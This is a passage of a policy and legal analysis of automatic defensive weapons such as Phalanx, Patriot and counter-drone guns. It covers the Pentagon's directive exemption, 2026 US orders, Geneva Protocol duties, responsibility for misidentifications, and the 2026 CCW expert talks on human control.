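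The escort defends an uncrewed surveillance drone, but the mission may be an attack, and the "attackers" may be air defence crews protecting their own country. The earlier formula for the harm of holding fire also gives a very different result here. No lives are lost if a real threat reaches the drone, so firing would be justified only if the probability of a threat exceeded 1, which is impossible. Counting lives alone, the escort should never fire automatically at anything that might be a harmless aircraft with people aboard. The result changes if soldiers on the ground depend on the drone's surveillance.

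An operator-supervised weapon must let its operator stop an engagement even when the weapon fails, and the directive includes jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. An escort is quite likely to lose its radio link over enemy territory, and if it keeps choosing targets after that, it doesn't seem to qualify for the exemption.

**A long-range battery beneath civil air routes.** A missile battery with a range of 100 km protects a base. An airliner that flies straight over the battery at cruising height and 250 metres a second stays within its range for more than 13 minutes. The same airliner would be out of reach of a gun with a 2 km range.

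Both texts call for "local defense", but the 2023 glossary doesn't define the phrase or set a distance. It could refer to the place being protected, in which case the battery qualifies whatever the range of its missiles. It could also mean that the weapon fires only near that place. I find the second reading more sensible, since short range is one reason automatic fire is acceptable. The battery could still fire automatically at ballistic missiles, whose speed and path normally distinguish them clearly from airliners, and require permission to fire at anything else.

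Suppose a crew launches an interceptor drone over a city towards a reported intruder, and the interceptor searches for something that looks like a drone. If a person has chosen which drone it should chase, the interceptor is semi-autonomous and needs no exemption. If it searches by itself, it is more like the Harpy than Phalanx, except that its targets fly. An interceptor that flies for ten minutes at 60 metres a second covers 36 km, and it may encounter police drones, delivery drones and the army's own drones.

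Whether the 2023 exemption covers an interceptor depends partly on what the interceptor protects. The wording about installations with personnel fits an interceptor launched to defend a barracks, but fits less well if the interceptor patrols to protect a city's residents, because a city is not ordinarily called an installation. If the interceptor destroys a drone carrying explosives, the wreckage will fall on whatever is below. When the interceptor guards a fixed site, the commander at least knows beforehand what that is.

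How crews use such a drone matters as much to its classification as what it can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, an attack drone made by the American company Anduril. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to engage. Used that way, the drone is semi-autonomous, but a change of orders could make it a supervised autonomous weapon.

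Neither version of the exemption covers a border gun that fires at people. The 2012 text excluded weapons that select humans, and the other version covers only materiel. Senior officials could still approve such a gun, so it isn't banned. The case is less clear for a gun that fires at vehicles, because a truck counts as materiel even with people in it. The gun's owner would still have to show that it was stopping a time-critical or saturation attack on an installation, and a truck driving towards a fence usually isn't one.

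The directive refers to a Pentagon dictionary for the meaning of "materiel" in "materiel target". In ordinary military usage the word means equipment, which includes a fighter with or without a pilot in it. The 2012 wording has much the same effect, since a weapon that recognises aircraft by speed and height isn't literally selecting humans. Supervised weapons that shoot at crewed aircraft therefore probably qualify for the exemption under both texts, although the argument that nobody is aboard the target doesn't apply to them.

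This is the weakest part of the exemption, because the Tornado, the F/A-18 and the two airliners described earlier were all crewed aircraft, and people died on each. The Pentagon could limit the exemption to munitions and uncrewed craft. For any other target, it could require either permission for each shot or a senior review. But bombers do attack ships, and a ship facing several at once might lose time it needed. The change would also not have saved the Tornado or the F/A-18, because Patriot had labelled them as missiles.

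### New orders in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires a review every year. It directs national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make sure that AI systems are reliable and controllable. It doesn't mention the exemption for defensive weapons.

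The memorandum's definition of "controllability" is looser than the directive's definition of operator supervision. It calls a system controllable if people can monitor its operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Switching off a gun after it has shot down the wrong aircraft would count as corrective action, whereas the directive requires that operators be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If the update adopted the memorandum's standard instead, it would considerably weaken the idea of a veto.

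The Pentagon missed the deadline. Officials were still revising the directive in late September, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that relays Washington Post reporting. No new text seems to have become public by the beginning of December, so the 2023 exemption appears to remain in force.

The military had already revised its targeting doctrine in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries the report by Bloomberg, which reviewed the unpublished document. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" and envisions systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", and warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight.

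For decades, Phalanx has acted without waiting for human approval while a person monitors it. But this doctrine covers how American forces choose what to attack, so it would extend that arrangement to cases where the enemy has launched nothing and the target may be full of people. The need for speed is a much weaker argument in those cases, because an attacker can often choose when to strike.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop" for critical decisions and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Phalanx does both in automatic mode, so the statement would be wrong if it were about all American weapons. It may be accurate if the official doesn't count a gun that follows fixed rules as AI.

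Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's counter-drone orders put more direct pressure on officials to approve requests. He issued a memo in late September 2026 and a corrected copy dated 5 November. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates defence against drones. Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection.

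The reporting rule reasonably aims to document risks that would otherwise go unrecorded, such as the risk a base commander runs while waiting a year for permission to use a jammer. But a commander can also fire at something harmless, and Vincent describes no similar record of approvals given too quickly. An official who has to explain only refusals will tend to approve requests.

The order keeps legal review. The corrected copy sends completed reviews through the task force's legal adviser to the Pentagon's general counsel. It drops an earlier passage that assigned a deputy general counsel to assist, including with reviews before fielding, and Pentagon spokespeople did not immediately explain why. Vincent doesn't mention letting weapons fire without permission, so the order seems to concern how fast units can get and use counter-drone weapons, rather than whether an operator must approve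 fire or can only veto it.

### Automatic counter-drone weapons in use

Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. That is about 171 drones a day. Ukraine has about as strong a reason to automate its defence as any country could have.

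The evidence that automation has helped defenders is strongest for the steps before firing. CSIS describes Delta, a Ukrainian battlefield program that combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians, and helps units tell friendly drones from enemy ones. CSIS also says automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine. A gun crew that gets a good track and a camera already pointing at the target needs much less time to decide, even if a crew member still pulls the trigger.

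There is much less independent evidence of guns or interceptors that choose drones and fire without approval. A manufacturer's video of a drone exploding doesn't show who authorised the shot or how many harmless objects were in view. To establish that a weapon was in automatic mode, an outsider would need its recorded settings or testimony from users with no financial interest in it.

Inconsistent vocabulary adds to the difficulty. CSIS states that "despite the marketing noise" nobody has fielded a drone that can do the whole job by itself, but later in the same paper it says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Both statements are about attack drones, which have received far more attention than the weapons that shoot at them.

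Misidentifications by counter-drone weapons are just as poorly documented. The known cases, the frigate Hessen's shots at an American drone and possibly the loss of three F-15s over Kuwait, seem to have involved human decisions. They suggest that people are more likely to fire at friendly aircraft when the sky is full of drones, but they provide no evidence about the error rate of automatic weapons. So few armed forces describe how they use automatic weapons that the lack of published machine errors is weak evidence of safety.

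### Whether to widen the exemption

Drones are the main argument for a wider exemption. They are cheap, they arrive in large numbers, and the software that recognises them needs frequent changes. If three busy officials had to approve every new version of a gun, soldiers could die because of the delay. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", since Russia learns from every engagement while others deliberate. It makes the fairly cautious proposal that American forces gain experience with autonomy in their own training and exercises.

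CSIS also wants to make the directive stricter by extending its definition of an autonomous weapon to software that selects targets and directs other weapons to fire at them. Networked defence makes this more urgent. If one program assigns drones as targets to 20 guns, an error in that program affects all 20, and a separate review of each gun might miss the error.

One argument against widening the exemption is that each extension has weakened at least one of the features that justified it. Networked defence can move the weapon away from the place it protects, and the clause on uncrewed vehicles no longer requires the defence to be local. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth a week after the June memorandum that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an adversary might deliberately cause such an accident. American bases abroad depend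 on the consent of the host country. If an enemy could trick a base's gun into shooting down a local airliner, the host might close the base, which would harm the United States more than most drone attacks.

I think the case for widening the exemption is weaker than it looks from the number of drones, because the 2023 text already exempts the weapon that a base under mass attack most needs. A supervised gun that fires at drones to protect people on an installation can skip the senior review today, even if it stands several kilometres away and gets its tracks from someone else's radar. The American soldiers killed by drones in Kuwait and Jordan died because nothing had detected the drones, and no exemption would have changed that.

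The strongest case for a new exemption is the protection of cities and power stations, which may not count as installations with personnel. The Pentagon could exempt weapons that protect them, while still requiring that the defence be local, the attack urgent and the targets materiel. It could also require local defence against an urgent attack when weapons protect uncrewed vehicles. An escort could then still shoot down a missile aimed at the drone beside it, but a weapon that searched for radars would need senior approval.

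## What the law requires, and who answers for a wrong engagement

The Pentagon's exemption determines which officials examine a weapon before it enters service. It does not change the law of armed conflict, which makes no exception for defence. The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 parties. The treaty places duties on people, who can meet most of them only in advance when a weapon fires within seconds.

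### The rules on attack

Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", so a Patriot crew guarding an air base owes civilians the same care as a bomber pilot does. Lawyers can argue about whether destroying a missile with nobody aboard is such an act, but the crew must take constant care to spare civilians either way, because Article 57 requires it in military operations generally.

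| Article | Rule | Where it matters for a supervised weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 52 | In case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian, and presume that a normally civilian object has no military use | An airliner that behaves oddly |
| 51 and 57 | Do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage | Debris and stray shells over a town |
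| 57 | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose means that keep civilian harm low | Settings, no-fire sectors, checks before firing |
| 57 | Cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military | The stop control, or an abort in flight |
| 58 | As far as feasible, keep military objectives out of densely populated areas | Where to put the battery |

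The presumptions are of limited help with an unknown track. The one in Article 52 covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. If a crew know that an aircraft is an airliner but suspect it of carrying troops, they must presume that it isn't carrying them. If they don't know what the aircraft is, they must rely mainly on the duty to verify in Article 57, though Article 50 still protects any civilians on board.

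No article specifies how much doubt is too much. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption about people applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information. It added that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. A court would ask whether the crew's belief was reasonable given what they knew, without setting a percentage for how certain they had to be.

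The Protocol's detailed rules also cover mainly attacks that may harm civilians on land. For combat at sea and in the air, Article 49 leaves the older rules in place, and Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions". When a destroyer fires at an aircraft over open water, the rules that apply are therefore mostly customary law, which binds states because they have long followed it as law. Customary law gives airliners much the same protection as the Protocol does.

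Several countries important to the development and use of these weapons have not joined the Protocol, including the United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Türkiye. Customary law still binds them, but they dispute how much of the Protocol has become custom. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* used to say that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. A July 2023 revision effectively reversed this by requiring commanders to presume that people and normally civilian objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. Commanders can still act without certainty if the information supports their decision.

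### An incoming missile, a silent aircraft and falling debris

A missile flying at a warship is unquestionably a military objective, so the rules for cases of doubt about whether a target is military hardly apply. The crew's main duty is to take care not to harm anyone who may be behind or below the missile.

An aircraft that doesn't answer is a much harder case. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, states amended the Chicago Convention, the basic treaty on civil aviation, to say that they must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The amendment preserves their rights under the UN Charter, including self-defence. In wartime an airliner is also protected as a civilian object unless somebody uses it for military purposes.

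A 2009 manual on air and missile warfare, drawn up by experts under a Harvard research programme, lists evidence a crew should use before attacking an aircraft. It includes visual identification, replies to radio warnings, radar and heat signatures, identification codes, formation, height, speed, course and information from air traffic control. The manual is a fair guide to what verification involves, though it is not a treaty. A missing IFF reply is only one item on the list, and the earlier arithmetic showed that it is weak evidence. An automatic rule that treated a missing reply as decisive beneath a civil air route would be hard to defend, because whoever wrote it had time to add a height or speed condition.

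The rule against excessive harm applies to debris from an interception. Suppose a gun hits a missile that is flying level at 300 metres a second, 1,000 metres above the ground. The wreckage takes about 14 seconds to fall and, ignoring air resistance, travels up to 4.3 km further on. An interception over empty fields can therefore drop burning fuel on a nearby town. No operator can work out where the wreckage will land with ten seconds left, though a planner with a map can, as can software designed to predict it.

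Whether the harm is excessive depends on where the missile was going. A small risk to the town is probably acceptable if the missile would have hit a barracks full of soldiers, but even a small risk is too much if it was heading for an empty field, because intercepting it gains nothing. Israel's Iron Dome predicts where each rocket will land, and its crews normally let those bound for open ground fall. Intercepting a missile aimed at the town itself is easy to justify in practice, although lawyers disagree about whether saving one's own civilians counts as a "military" advantage.

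In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Polish and NATO officials concluded that Ukraine had probably fired it at incoming Russian missiles, and NATO's secretary general said Russia was at fault. That is reasonable as a political judgment, but under Article 51 one side's violations do not release the other from its duty to take precautions, so a defender must still consider where its own missiles will come down if they miss.

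### What is feasible when ten seconds remain

Britain's declaration defines "feasible" as practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, humanitarian and military. An operator with ten seconds can perhaps check one fact, but the law does not require any check from an operator with only three seconds, because that is too little time to make one.

But Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and in automatic mode that description fits the officer who switched the mode on better than the person watching the screen. The officer may have had hours to take precautions. Two captains might both put a gun in automatic mode before a raid. One has asked when civil helicopters will be flying to a nearby oil platform, blocked the gun from firing along their route, tested the IFF equipment and set a limit of 20 minutes. The other has done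 none of this. In each case the gun shoots down a civil helicopter that has strayed from its route before the operator can react. The operators acted identically, but only the second captain failed to take feasible precautions.

It makes more sense to treat activation as the decision to attack, even though no target exists yet when the captain turns the switch. Article 57 requires people to verify "the objectives to be attacked", and nobody can verify a missile that the enemy hasn't launched. But if activation weren't the decision, an automatic engagement would be an attack that no person had decided on, and nobody would have the duty to verify. When he activates the system, the captain can check that the target category is narrow and that nothing harmless nearby is likely to fit it.

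This reading works well for fast sea-skimming missiles over open water but badly for a category such as "aircraft that do not reply", because someone checking at nine in the morning cannot know what will be in the air at noon. The person who set the mode therefore has to keep checking or assign somebody else to do it.

The duty to cancel an attack applies when the mistake "becomes apparent", but a crew who never check a second source of information may never notice it. Arranging for someone to check should therefore count as a feasible precaution. Once the weapon has fired shells that the crew cannot call back, the duty can protect only the next target.

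### Who answers

Most of the wrong engagements described earlier hit the shooter's own side or an ally. The rules on attack protect civilians, so a Patriot crew that kills an allied pilot by mistake normally answers under its own country's military law, if at all. The law of armed conflict matters most in the airliner cases.

The state is the easiest to hold responsible. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything its armed forces do, and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. A claimant doesn't have to identify the person who made the mistake. In 1996 the United States settled a case at the International Court of Justice by agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed when USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, but it admitted no liability. Canada, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine brought a case against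 Iran in the same court in 2023 over the Ukrainian airliner.

Individuals are harder to hold responsible. Attacking civilians is a war crime if the attacker does it intentionally, and someone who honestly mistakes an airliner for a fighter lacks that intent. This gap in accountability predates autonomous weapons, though people often attribute it to them. The US Navy punished nobody for the Vincennes shootdown, where a captain made the decision. Automation may widen the gap by letting each person involved blame someone else.

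**The designer** has the most time to prevent a wrong engagement but faces the least legal risk. The criteria that classified a British Tornado as a missile were far too broad, and engineers had years to narrow them. Article 36 of the Protocol requires the state, not the designer, to review the legality of new weapons. Families of the passengers killed by Vincennes also sued the companies that built Aegis, but a US appeals court threw out their claims in 1992 because the case arose from combat. That outcome has some merit, because an armed force writes the requirements, accepts the product and decides where to use it. The argument is much weaker when a company keeps quiet about a defect it knows of, as the maker of the South African gun did about a failed pin.

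**The commander** may answer for crimes by subordinates that he knew about, or had reason to know about, and failed to prevent. This doctrine doesn't cover a gun's wrong engagements, because a gun is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. The commander may still answer for his own conduct in choosing automatic mode, leaving it on, or putting an untrained crew at the console.

**The operator** is the most visible candidate for blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a largely automatic system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The record gives her worry some support, but less than one might expect.

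| Case | What happened to individuals |
|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | US investigators found no negligence |
| F/A-18, 2003 | An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director |
| South African gun, 2007 | The board of inquiry ruled out human negligence |
| Ukrainian airliner, 2020 | An Iranian court jailed the missile unit's commander and gave nine others shorter sentences |

The F/A-18 case comes closest to what Elish describes, because the board blamed the tactical director for not stopping missiles that he probably didn't know were chasing a jet. The Iranian case is different, because the man at the missile unit fired without the permission his rules required. Relatives of the victims still objected that the trial spared senior officials, and he certainly didn't make the decision to leave the airspace open. Across the four cases, the more common result is that no individual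 is held to account.

It is fair to blame an operator only if he had the time, the information and a working control. With the earlier figures, the operator of a close-in gun has 12 seconds to save a returning jet, and a single check takes ten, so it would be unjust to blame him for glancing at another screen. Against a lone slow drone he has 147 seconds, and if he never looks, he should have to explain why. An armed force could write down these times for each target category before it deploys the weapon. Where the operator has less time than a check takes, whoever ordered automatic mode should answer for the result.

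Nobody can apply such a test without records, and the Patriot battalion's data recorders were reportedly not working in 2003.

Governments at least agree that the machine cannot be held responsible. The United States said in a statement to other governments, *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), that machines "are not intervening moral agents" and that people do not escape responsibility by using a weapon with autonomous functions. That principle is right, but it doesn't settle which person is responsible when an engineer, a captain and an operator each did part of the job.

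### How much human control is enough

The American directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but sets no fixed minimum. The best argument for this wording is that it lets the level vary with the situation, since what is appropriate for a gun at sea may not be for a missile battery near an airport. More manual control can also do harm, as when a tired gunner aims worse than a computer. The directive does keep a person involved because, as Sari (2026) notes, it defines an operator as a person, so a human must make any assessment it reserves to the operator. The standard's weakness is that the people who choose an arrangement can call almost anything appropriate.

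The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" from 2013. It is meant to set a minimum standard, which is that somebody must understand what the weapon will do and be able to affect it. The United States has long resisted the phrase, arguing that the law of armed conflict contains no such requirement. The Protocol's text supports that argument, since it never mentions human control. But the Protocol gives people duties to verify, weigh and cancel, and they can't perform those duties for a weapon whose behaviour they neither understand nor influence.

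Bode and Watts think that air defence has already made the idea of human control meaningless. Over decades, armed forces automated one function after another without public debate, and a person with a screen and a few seconds to act came to count as normal supervision. If diplomats treat these weapons as an acceptable model, they will approve the same nominal control for new ones. The Patriot losses strongly support this argument, but it is less persuasive for a gun that fires only at supersonic missiles, because the operator contributes little and can get little wrong.

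The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants operators to be able to supervise a weapon and intervene in time. Taken strictly, that would rule out automatic fire at a missile that arrives too fast for the operator to veto the shot. But the ICRC also asks for limits on a weapon's targets and on where and how long it operates, and those limits make such a weapon tolerable.

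The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The paper's reason is that a tank stays a military objective, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying schoolchildren by the time the weapon strikes.

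The ICRC's rule would limit automatic engagement to targets that are military by nature. Phalanx and Patriot would easily comply when they fire at missiles, but a counter-drone gun might not. A Shahed attack drone is military by nature, whereas a shop-bought quadcopter carrying a grenade is a civilian product that has become a military objective through its use. The gun could probably engage the Shahed automatically but would need a person's decision for the quadcopter. That would be awkward for soldiers under attack from small drones, which they face far more often than cruise missiles. The rule also can't prevent misclassification. Anti-radiation missiles are military by nature too, but Patriot misclassified a friendly jet as one.

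Horowitz thinks that human judgment is what matters and that talk of loops is misleading. A pilot who cannot call back a homing missile is out of the loop for the last part of its flight, yet nobody doubts that he decided on the attack. Someone who presses "approve" every five seconds is in the loop but may not be exercising any judgment. This is a good criticism of the vocabulary, but it is less helpful for an automatic mode that runs all day.

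Brennan Deveraux, a US Army strategist, argues that armed forces should define human judgment across the whole engagement. That would mean stating who judges what, and when, for the nine steps from search to assessment. For example, a captain might judge the target category and the traffic before the watch, an operator might judge flagged tracks, and there might be no human judgment of the last shot at a sea-skimming missile. Writing this down would also make it easier to establish afterwards who was responsible. The risk is that the document would assume ideal conditions, even on a ship whose IFF equipment has been failing for weeks.

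Careful settings can make up for an operator's lack of real control when the targets are missiles, shells or rockets. But if the target is an aircraft that may have people aboard, requiring permission to fire, or at least allowing enough time for a real check, is worth the drawbacks.

### What the experts adopted in September 2026

Governments negotiate about these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that also covers mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts met formally for 30 days to work on "elements of an instrument", a list of points a future agreement might contain.

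They adopted their report on Friday 4 September 2026. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gave that date to a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) dates the end of the talks to the early hours of 5 September. Both dates can be right, because the chair had proposed that evening to "stop the clock", which would let the meeting run past midnight and still formally count as 4 September.

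The GGE on LAWS already said in its 2023 report that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). The group's *Rolling text* (2025), its working draft of December 2025, sets out these limits more fully. The table compares that draft with what participants and observers have reported about the result.

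| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Target types, duration, area, number of engagements | States should limit all four | It specifies how people exercise control and judgment; these limits are not among the reported cuts |
| Intervention | Timely deactivation, or a way for the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself | Not among the reported cuts |
| Changes to the mission | The system may not significantly change its own mission parameters | A provision on mission parameters was still there on the last evening |
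| Military objects only | States should restrict use to these, within a defined perimeter | The ICRC says that the restriction to objects military by nature had gone by July |
| Ethical considerations | States should have due regard for them | Removed |
| Applicable law | International law, especially humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only |

Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered three days before adoption, confirms that the draft under discussion still limited the type of target, time, space and number of engagements, and required a means of deactivation. These provisions probably survived in some form. The adopted wording is in the final report, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

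Changes in the last week also weakened other parts of the text. The chair explained on 3 September that he had dropped a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters because some states rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing duties, according to the session transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The final version also lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The first two were perhaps the draft's most useful terms for a counter-drone gun with a trained classifier. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes.

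The text does not exclude existing defensive weapons. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the chair said that the experts' description of these weapons depends on what a system can do. The group had considered proposals to go by its purpose or primary function, but did not adopt them. He added that a system is covered if people give it only a category of targets and it determines which objects to attack, but not if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the group of targets, such as a particular formation.

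That is close to the line the US directive draws between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and Phalanx in automatic mode falls on the autonomous side. Because the test is capability, a Phalanx set to manual would seem to be covered too, since an operator could switch it to automatic. The December draft allowed for a later decision to exclude certain types of system, and close-in guns are an obvious candidate.

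Some states wanted the experts to go further. Bangladesh argued, in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that human control "should not end with defining a category of targets" but should extend to specific targets. As a binding rule, this would abolish supervised fire in its current form, because no officer can pick out a particular missile before the enemy launches it. Ireland made a narrower point, which is easier to accept, that the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer and farther a weapon operates.

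None of this requires a navy to change anything today, because the elements are not a treaty. Türkiye stated before adoption that they create no new legal obligations, and that references to control do not require constant direct human control over a weapon. It also understood the text to permit autonomous self-protection within parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. Those are one government's readings, but the report itself leaves open the nature of any future instrument. If states later made the limits binding, a crew that switches Phalanx to automatic for a short raid over open sea would have little to change, but a crew that leaves a battery in automatic mode all day beneath an air route would have difficulty complying.

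### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts' report went to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency relaying Reuters, reported that around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own forms of control.

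The conference agreed to let the experts elaborate an instrument. The Turkish broadcaster A News reports that their mandate covers 2027 and 2028, and that in 2028 they are to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The word "elaborate" was the compromise. It commits states to work on a text but not necessarily a treaty, which a negotiating mandate would have required.

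Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to A News. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that in October 163 states at the UN General Assembly had backed a call for negotiations. Both descriptions are accurate, because the experts have a firmer task than before but any one party can still block the outcome. That includes the United States, which operates Phalanx, Patriot and Aegis. Campaigners have suggested moving the talks to the General Assembly, where no single country has a veto, but a treaty made there would bind only the states that chose to join it.
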